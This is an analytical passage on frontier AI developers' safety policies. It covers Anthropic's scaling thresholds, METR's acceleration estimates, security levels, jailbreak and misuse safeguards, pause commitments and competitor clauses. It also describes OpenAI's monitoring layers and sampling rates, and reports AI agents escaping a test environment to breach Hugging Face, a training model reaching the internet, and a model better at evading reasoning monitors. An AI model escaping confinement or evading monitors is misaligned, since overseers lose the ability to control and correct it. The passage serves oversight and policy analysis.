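To know how big its buffer was, Anthropic would have had to predict from a test score how much six times as much effective compute would improve that ability. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Researchers can forecast a model's general performance from its compute fairly well, but a narrower skill, such as planning a laboratory procedure, may barely improve for a long time and then improve quickly. Anthropic thought that relying on rough estimates posed minimal risk while abilities were still growing fairly smoothly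 with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

### The lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024

Anthropic reported four shortfalls after reviewing its first year under the policy. In one unnamed area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones they considered better, without amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment.

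Anthropic said all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, especially as the testers used the time to improve their elicitation. The missing elicitation is more worrying because it makes a model look safer than it is, and the error can't be detected from the score. Anthropic considered a substantial underestimate unlikely and began tracking such gaps, but it was judging the importance of its own mistakes.

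In response to the late tests, Anthropic's new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six so that teams would not rush their elicitation. This is reasonable, since a poor test done on time can give false reassurance, but it also doubled the time in which a deployed model could improve without anyone checking it. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking whether it was following them.

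### "Reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

Tests often do not clearly show whether a model is above or below a threshold, so the developer has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required stronger safeguards unless the evidence sufficiently established that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

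Most of the well-known rulings fall into this uncertain middle.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with CBRN weapons, requiring ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High without definite evidence |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyberattacks | Treated as High without definite evidence |
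| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyberattacks | Reached |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, no particular model | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Met, on the basis of expected future models |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, each plus or minus 13 points. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying of a novice trying to make something like COVID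 that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Producing a weapon takes much more than a good written plan, so even a large difference in scores did not settle whether the model had passed the threshold.

OpenAI gave much the same reason two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution against cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities.

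Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security holes and ways to attack them without step-by-step direction. That closely matches OpenAI's description of the Critical level, so the company no longer needed to appeal to caution.

A developer can apply the same safeguards whether it decides that a model has reached a threshold or that this "cannot be ruled out". Saying that the threshold has been reached is a claim about what the model can do, which a hospital or a bank might want to act on. "Cannot be ruled out" means that the developer no longer has tests showing that the model is below the threshold. The rulings of 2025 do not prove that chatbots could already guide novices to a biological weapon.

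A developer can also be cautious more easily when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first applied them. When it applied them, it also announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4, the next level up. Obsolete pointed out that this fell short of Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first, and a spokesperson responded that the 2023 policy was "outdated". By May 2025 the company's policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests for its warning signs, so outsiders could not easily check the claim that ASL-4 was unnecessary.

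### Why AI research is the hard case

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By then, its models scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for those tests to be of much further use. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

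Anthropic admitted that it was finding this threshold harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It partly avoided the problem by publishing a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

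Two weeks after that ruling, Anthropic rewrote its policy. One threshold in Version 3.0 was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others doubling the speed at which AI models improve. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant the latter.

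Reported productivity gains can be much larger than the actual increase in a team's speed. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. If AI makes half of a team's work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time. The team then works only about 1.85 times as fast.

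*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the July 2026 policy is more exact about what counts. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, a phrase that proved very important in November.

### What METR measured

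METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this acceleration. METR did the work from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and looked at data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models.

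METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

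The confidence interval includes 2, so the measurement alone does not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The answer also depends on the baseline period. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's February wording referred to 2018 to 2024. These periods overlap only in the last ten months of 2024. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

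Small changes in the baseline can change whether the threshold is reached. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives Anthropic's own figures from that time. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point, the index had gone from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. If the earlier pace had been 14 points a year, the ratio would have been 2.06, which is above the threshold. If it had been 18, the ratio would have been only 1.6.

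Moving the turning point has an even larger effect. If it is set at Claude Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figures show a 4.28-fold acceleration. That result depends on one jump of about 8 points between two models, so it is poor evidence of a lasting trend.

The July policy's second comparison makes the baseline even more contentious. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If that speed-up lasted long enough to count as "extended" progress, it belongs in the baseline, which makes the current pace look less exceptional.

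The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the analysis in other ways. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at real work.

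METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. An 80 percent share easily meets that requirement, and even half might be enough. If the policy required AI to double the pace by itself, Anthropic would not have reached the threshold. On the simplest reading, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level.

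### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. There is a good case for this. The central estimate was very close to two, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this.

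Cotra was giving her own view. METR's formal verdict covers an earlier date and is more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

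According to the public version of the August report, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A company that insists on the exact number can therefore keep reporting that it is just below the threshold long after it would have been sensible to act.

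### What Anthropic declared in November 2026

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

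Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that it was not relying on observations of current models. The determination therefore applies to the company's pace of development and does not name a model. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). In that model's system card, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold under the policy.

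These two documents are consistent, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. That rule is reasonable because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for proof would always decide late. The rule serves the purpose that the sixfold buffer was meant to serve in 2023. It also depends on forecasting, which Anthropic had found too difficult in 2024.

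Under the policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep fuller records of AI development, pursue ambitious security research and check systematically for misalignment, among other measures. The plans Zinner describes do not include a pause, although Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. In the prospectus, the company said that it had met the threshold and was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", but it did not announce that any particular new safeguard was in force.

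The choice of document may have affected the decision about the threshold. A company selling shares can be sued if its prospectus omits a serious risk, which gives it a reason to declare early that a threshold has been reached. It also has a reason to impress investors with how fast it is improving. These motives have little to do with safety, though they don't make the decision wrong.

On the day METR published its study, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

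Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models during its study, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other material, from the published version.

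## What safeguards a crossed threshold requires

A developer whose model crosses a threshold should secure the model's weights against theft and protect the deployed model against misuse. In December 2025, METR found that all twelve policies included deployment protections and all but Naver's included weight security.

These counts include promises that don't depend on a threshold. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, promise to protect their weights but have no capability thresholds. Only nine of the twelve developers both promise weight security and set a capability threshold.

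### Named standards and "appropriate" measures

The wording that links a threshold to a safeguard ranges from strict to very loose. OpenAI uses the word "require". Amazon promises that its developers will apply "appropriate safeguards", and Microsoft uses its risk levels to inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment". In August 2025, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Some of these companies list measures elsewhere in their policies, but listing a measure doesn't specify how well it has to work.

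A company that promises appropriate safeguards would break that promise by doing nothing. But if its safeguards were inadequate, it could still claim to have kept the promise, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

xAI did offer one measurable standard, its limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions. Though a poor capability threshold, the limit makes more sense as a test of safeguards, since refusing is exactly what the safeguards should achieve.

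OpenAI falls in between. For each safeguard, its staff choose a way to measure effectiveness and a pass mark. They might measure how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts testers can open undetected. But the framework does not give the pass marks, and OpenAI calls its list of misuse safeguards illustrative.

### Security levels

Security is easier to standardise, because a company can name the attackers it expects to keep out. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defined each level by the strongest attack its defences would probably stop, and described the attackers by their numbers, time and budget. The last column matches these levels to the 2025 editions of two policies.

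| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Where the policies fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | – |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Google DeepMind's thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research; roughly Anthropic's ASL-3 |
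| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Google DeepMind's threshold for automating AI research; roughly Anthropic's aim for ASL-4 |
| SL5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | – |

Google DeepMind cites RAND's security levels directly. It recommends the strongest security for models that can do AI research, which makes sense because a thief could use such a model to build other dangerous models.

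Anthropic's ASL-3 standard roughly matches SL3. When the company first applied it in May 2025, TIME reported that Anthropic had protected its model against theft by non-state attackers but still considered itself vulnerable to nation states. SL3 also covers insiders, but Anthropic had just removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3.

The two companies therefore aim to stop different attackers at a similar biological threshold. A gang with ten experts and a million dollars could defeat SL2 security, the minimum Google DeepMind recommends, but Anthropic's ASL-3 should keep it out. Google's actual security may well be better than that minimum.

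Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024. Employees would need a hardware security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval to access the model weights, and the access would be temporary. The company also planned to place fake weights on its systems as bait, which would set off an alarm if anyone touched them.

OpenAI requires similar practices for models at its High level, including strict limits on access, security staff on call around the clock, and outside audits. It cites general standards such as ISO 27001 but does not name a RAND level or describe the attacker its defences should stop. An auditor could therefore confirm that OpenAI follows these practices without learning whether they would stop a criminal syndicate.

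### The layers of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's plans of October 2024 also described four layers of protection against misuse, each meant to catch what the previous one missed.

Access control determines which protections apply to which customer. Most customers get the standard set. A safety tester who needs looser protections has to pass a check on both their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work.

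The next layer consists of classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers. They update their scores while the main model is still writing, so the system can stop a dangerous answer partway through. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic improved the classifiers to recognise the long chains of specific questions that someone building a biological weapon might ask. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company concentrated on weapons that could cause something like a pandemic rather than trying to block every possible weapon, partly so that the model remained useful to legitimate customers.

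Monitoring conversations afterward can be more thorough because no customer is waiting for an answer. In Anthropic's example, a cheap model would skim the conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.

The last layer is the response to newly found jailbreaks. Staff retrain the classifiers on the new method and, if that takes time, adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. Anthropic also pays people to report universal jailbreaks, which get past all the safeguards at once. By the launch of Claude Opus 4, the programme had found one. Anthropic fixed it and paid the researcher $25,000.

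This layer can fail if somebody uses a jailbreak before the company learns about it. That is tolerable for most kinds of abuse, but a single success with a pandemic agent could kill millions of people. Kaplan said that Anthropic had made jailbreaks "very, very difficult", but he did not claim that the system was perfect.

Attackers can also split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that in November 2026, Anthropic began offering business customers a system that looks for patterns across many requests. The customer stores its own data, and its security team reviews the flagged conversations, which Anthropic cannot read, and reports back. This protects confidential data but relies on the customer's security team being honest and competent.

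### When the protections are due

OpenAI's two levels are the clearest example of requiring protections earlier for more dangerous models. The table is based on the April 2025 framework.

| Risk | Due at High | Due at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Security during development; misuse safeguards before outside release | Safeguards and security during development |
| Cyberattacks | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Safeguards and security during development |
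| AI self-improvement | Security during development | Safeguards and security during development |

Cyberattacks get an extra requirement at High because a model that is good at hacking could be dangerous inside the company. If it could get around the systems that confine and monitor it, OpenAI might also lose its ability to track the other risks. OpenAI could argue that the model cannot carry out the harm by itself, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would stop it in time.

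When a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security safeguards, even though much of the danger would come from the company's own use of the model. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the first model OpenAI released at that level was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. The company also increased its monitoring and checks on the model's alignment beyond what the table requires.

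The framework did not include a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI was already tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in when it warned, on 7 August 2026, that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter rules for work with the model. Code written by a model had to run in a more isolated environment, and breaking into one part of the system should not be enough to reach the internet. Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs remained paused until staff could move them.

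OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Before the break-in, it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and more powerful systems investigate anything suspicious. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

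OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September and released the model two days later. It had strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT might ask a user to review a flagged action, while for customers using the model through their own software, the task would stop.

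Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the release. The company clearly did a lot in that time, some of it expensive. But its framework had no published standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders could not check the finished protections against one set beforehand.

### Safety cases and monitoring

A safety case is more demanding than a list of protections because the developer has to show how they work together. In a safety case for a training run, the developer might argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that its test environment would contain an attempt, and that monitors would catch an escape before it did serious damage.

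Suppose each of these protections fails one time in ten (an invented figure). If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in 1,000 times (0.1³). If whatever defeats the test environment also defeats the monitors, all three fail together once in 100 times. A safety case should therefore address whether the protections share a weakness as well as how reliable each one is.

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's first guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning. They included keeping records that an AI agent could not alter and tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested. Under the guidelines, automated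 graders also should not see a model's written reasoning, since training could then teach the model to hide its intentions.

Google DeepMind reviews safety cases when deciding whether to release models that have reached a threshold. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research.

One of OpenAI's incidents shows why it needed more than one protection, since monitoring caught a breach that confinement had failed to prevent. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

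OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in. Its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system after studying that incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

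OpenAI's monitoring also depends on its first layer detecting a problem. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the next layer reviews a random 5 percent of the activity that the first does not flag. If a misbehaving agent left 20 separate traces and the first layer missed them all, the next would have about a 64 percent chance of examining at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the first layer and go straight to the more thorough review.

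The post of 18 November described protections for the whole life of a model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It had previously kept connections to a few services for purposes such as logging, but Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents looking for weaknesses found them in almost all of these services.

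OpenAI also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each need to add their own off switch.

Internal use is harder to secure, because employees may give a model access to the wider internet, Slack messages and the company's code. OpenAI said it relies more on alignment and live monitoring for internal use. This makes it worrying that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most. OpenAI's monitors also examine actions, so a model would have to hide more than its reasoning to escape notice.

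### Models with published weights

Most of these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer publishes the weights, securing them against theft no longer matters, and users can run the model without classifiers or monitoring like Anthropic's.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups current practice into five measures. Two of them, monitoring and access control, largely stop working once a model's weights are public. Developers can still remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test it before release. But users can train the refusals away, so the tests have to measure what the model could do after someone has tried to remove them. OpenAI requires a new assessment if publishing a model's weights means its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and suggests that testers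 train the model further, as an attacker might.

Meta built much of its reputation in AI on publishing weights, but its 2025 policy would keep a model rated high risk within a core research team until the company had reduced the risk to moderate. This is a sensible rule for published weights, but it relies heavily on accurate tests because Meta could not recall a model after publishing it. A company that sells access can still tighten its safeguards after underestimating a model.

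NVIDIA also publishes model weights and sells software for customising models. Under its 2025 policy, it would at first restrict a frontier model's weights to essential staff, and its software would limit customers' ability to retrain such models without safeguards. But anyone who had downloaded the weights could use different software. NVIDIA also has no capability threshold, so no level of ability would require it to make the initial restriction permanent.

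## When a developer must stop, and how that promise changed

The original idea was that if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the developer would stop until they were. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Six policies had both, and only Cohere's had neither.

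The table summarises the wording METR quoted. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced the policies it comes from.

| Developer | When it would halt release | When it would halt development |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Will pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | The same |
| G42 | Must restrict release if it lacks the required protection against misuse | Must pause if it lacks the required security |
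| Anthropic | Will withdraw a model if even temporary measures are inadequate | Will pause training of comparable or stronger models until security is ready |
| Meta | Will not release a high-risk model | Will stop at critical risk if it cannot reduce the risk |
| OpenAI | Does not release a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk | Halts at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
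| Google DeepMind | Gives examples of when it would accept the risk | The same |
| Amazon | Will not release a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards | – |
| xAI | Releases only models that meet its test limits | – |
| Naver | "Should" release only if safeguards have proven effective | – |
| Magic | – | Will halt if its tests for dangerous abilities are not ready |
| NVIDIA | – | Has ways to pause "when necessary" |
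| Cohere | – | – |

### How firm the wording is

Microsoft makes the plainest promise, that it "will pause" both development and release. NVIDIA's phrase "when necessary" leaves open who decides and what would make a pause necessary, so an employee who thought a project should stop could not use it to show that the company had promised to stop.

In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind described when it would find a risk acceptable and carry on, but did not promise to stop. It introduced the conditions with "if, for example", so it could also carry on for unlisted reasons. One listed condition is that its security matches that of other models with similar abilities, which Google DeepMind could meet while guarding its weights badly if every other developer did the same.

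OpenAI's wording is stricter, but it has two weak points. First, OpenAI promised in its April 2025 framework to halt development of a Critical model "until we have specified" suitable safeguards. Taken literally, this means staff could end the halt by writing down a standard. That alone probably isn't enough, because OpenAI also requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. Second, OpenAI's leaders may accept "any residual risks" when they decide on a release.

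Meta promised to pause if a model appeared to uniquely enable one of its attack scenarios. Its staff would then look for other barriers between the scenario and a catastrophe. If they found any, Meta would add new scenarios to its policy and assess the model again. This process is partly reasonable, but it lets the company change a threshold after a model has reached it.

Amazon and xAI had conditions only for release, which does little about theft.

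If one of Magic's models scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, and Magic has not yet developed adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it will halt further development until it has. Most of the other conditions apply only after a test has found a dangerous ability. METR does not count Magic among the nine developers with a condition for halting release, although Magic says it will require protections before making a dangerous model widely available.

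### Exceptions for reckless rivals

A developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that carries on, and the rival may be less careful. For this reason, several developers have included an exception to their promises, usually called a competitor clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the two such clauses that Anthropic had before 2026.

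| Clause | What rivals must be doing | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Creating unacceptably high risks that the developer has tried every other way to prevent | Continue scaling |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passing one of Anthropic's thresholds, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
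| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Applying a certain level of security to similar models | Treat the same level as adequate |

The second version of Anthropic's policy made the exception much easier to use. The 2023 clause applied in an "extreme emergency", and its example involved a "clearly bad actor". The 2024 clause required only that a competitor have a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, a situation that could easily arise in ordinary commercial competition. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

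METR's clause and OpenAI's both require an announcement, but with very different messages. Under METR's clause, a company has to admit that its scaling is no longer safe, and a government that heard this would know it had an emergency. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI promised to first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed. Its announcement would come with an assurance that things were still under control.

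OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how much it can weaken its safeguards at once, but that limit loosens if the rival weakens its own. If the least careful developer weakened its safeguards every year, OpenAI could do the same and still be slightly more protective.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network.

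If such measures were not enough to prevent misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer customers a model below the threshold. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It would also monitor any new model during training. If that model was at least as capable as the one it could not secure, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Anthropic never published such a detailed plan for ASL-4, where the promise would have been harder to keep. In March 2025 it had also dropped its 2023 promise to define each level's tests in advance. Anthropic wrote in the policy's change log that this rule added unnecessary complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

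### What replaced the duty to pause

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic began separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It hoped to promote the industry recommendations by example and through lobbying, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most on AI that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by top state agencies. Anthropic could carry out its own plan for this threshold, which includes security research and fuller records, without reaching SL4.

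Anthropic promised more for known chemical and biological weapons, where it would keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Two new kinds of document partly replaced the old duty. In Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other protections, though Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower goals just because it missed them.

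### When Anthropic would still stop

Anthropic kept some duties to delay, but they depend on its competitors. These duties, set out in Appendix A, apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead is three months and its rivals keep working, the required delay can last only about three months, even if the safety problem takes a year to solve.

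Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection before it continues.

Suppose Anthropic has two competitors with equally capable models, one very careful and one careless. Neither ground for delay applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and the careless company cannot make a strong argument for safety. The least careful competitor therefore determines whether Anthropic has to stop. If the careful company has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

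Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about other companies to tell whether these conditions apply. Since it promises to delay only with clear or strong evidence, it will usually be free to continue when it is uncertain. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the old policy, under which Anthropic started with strong requirements and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts with weaker requirements and raises them if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

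Version 3.1 clarifies that "progress" means the improvement of models, not staff productivity. This matters for Appendix A because productivity can double well before overall progress does. If "progress" had meant productivity, the duties to delay could have applied earlier.

### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models.

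This argument depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's models add three. If Anthropic pauses, its one point disappears, but the total still rises from four to five if the rival takes the lead and adds five. If the rival adds only 3.5, the total falls to 3.5. A pause might even reduce the rival's share by alarming governments. Anthropic did not estimate any of these effects, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

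Anthropic also thought the old policy might be impossible to follow. In its announcement, it cited RAND's finding that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

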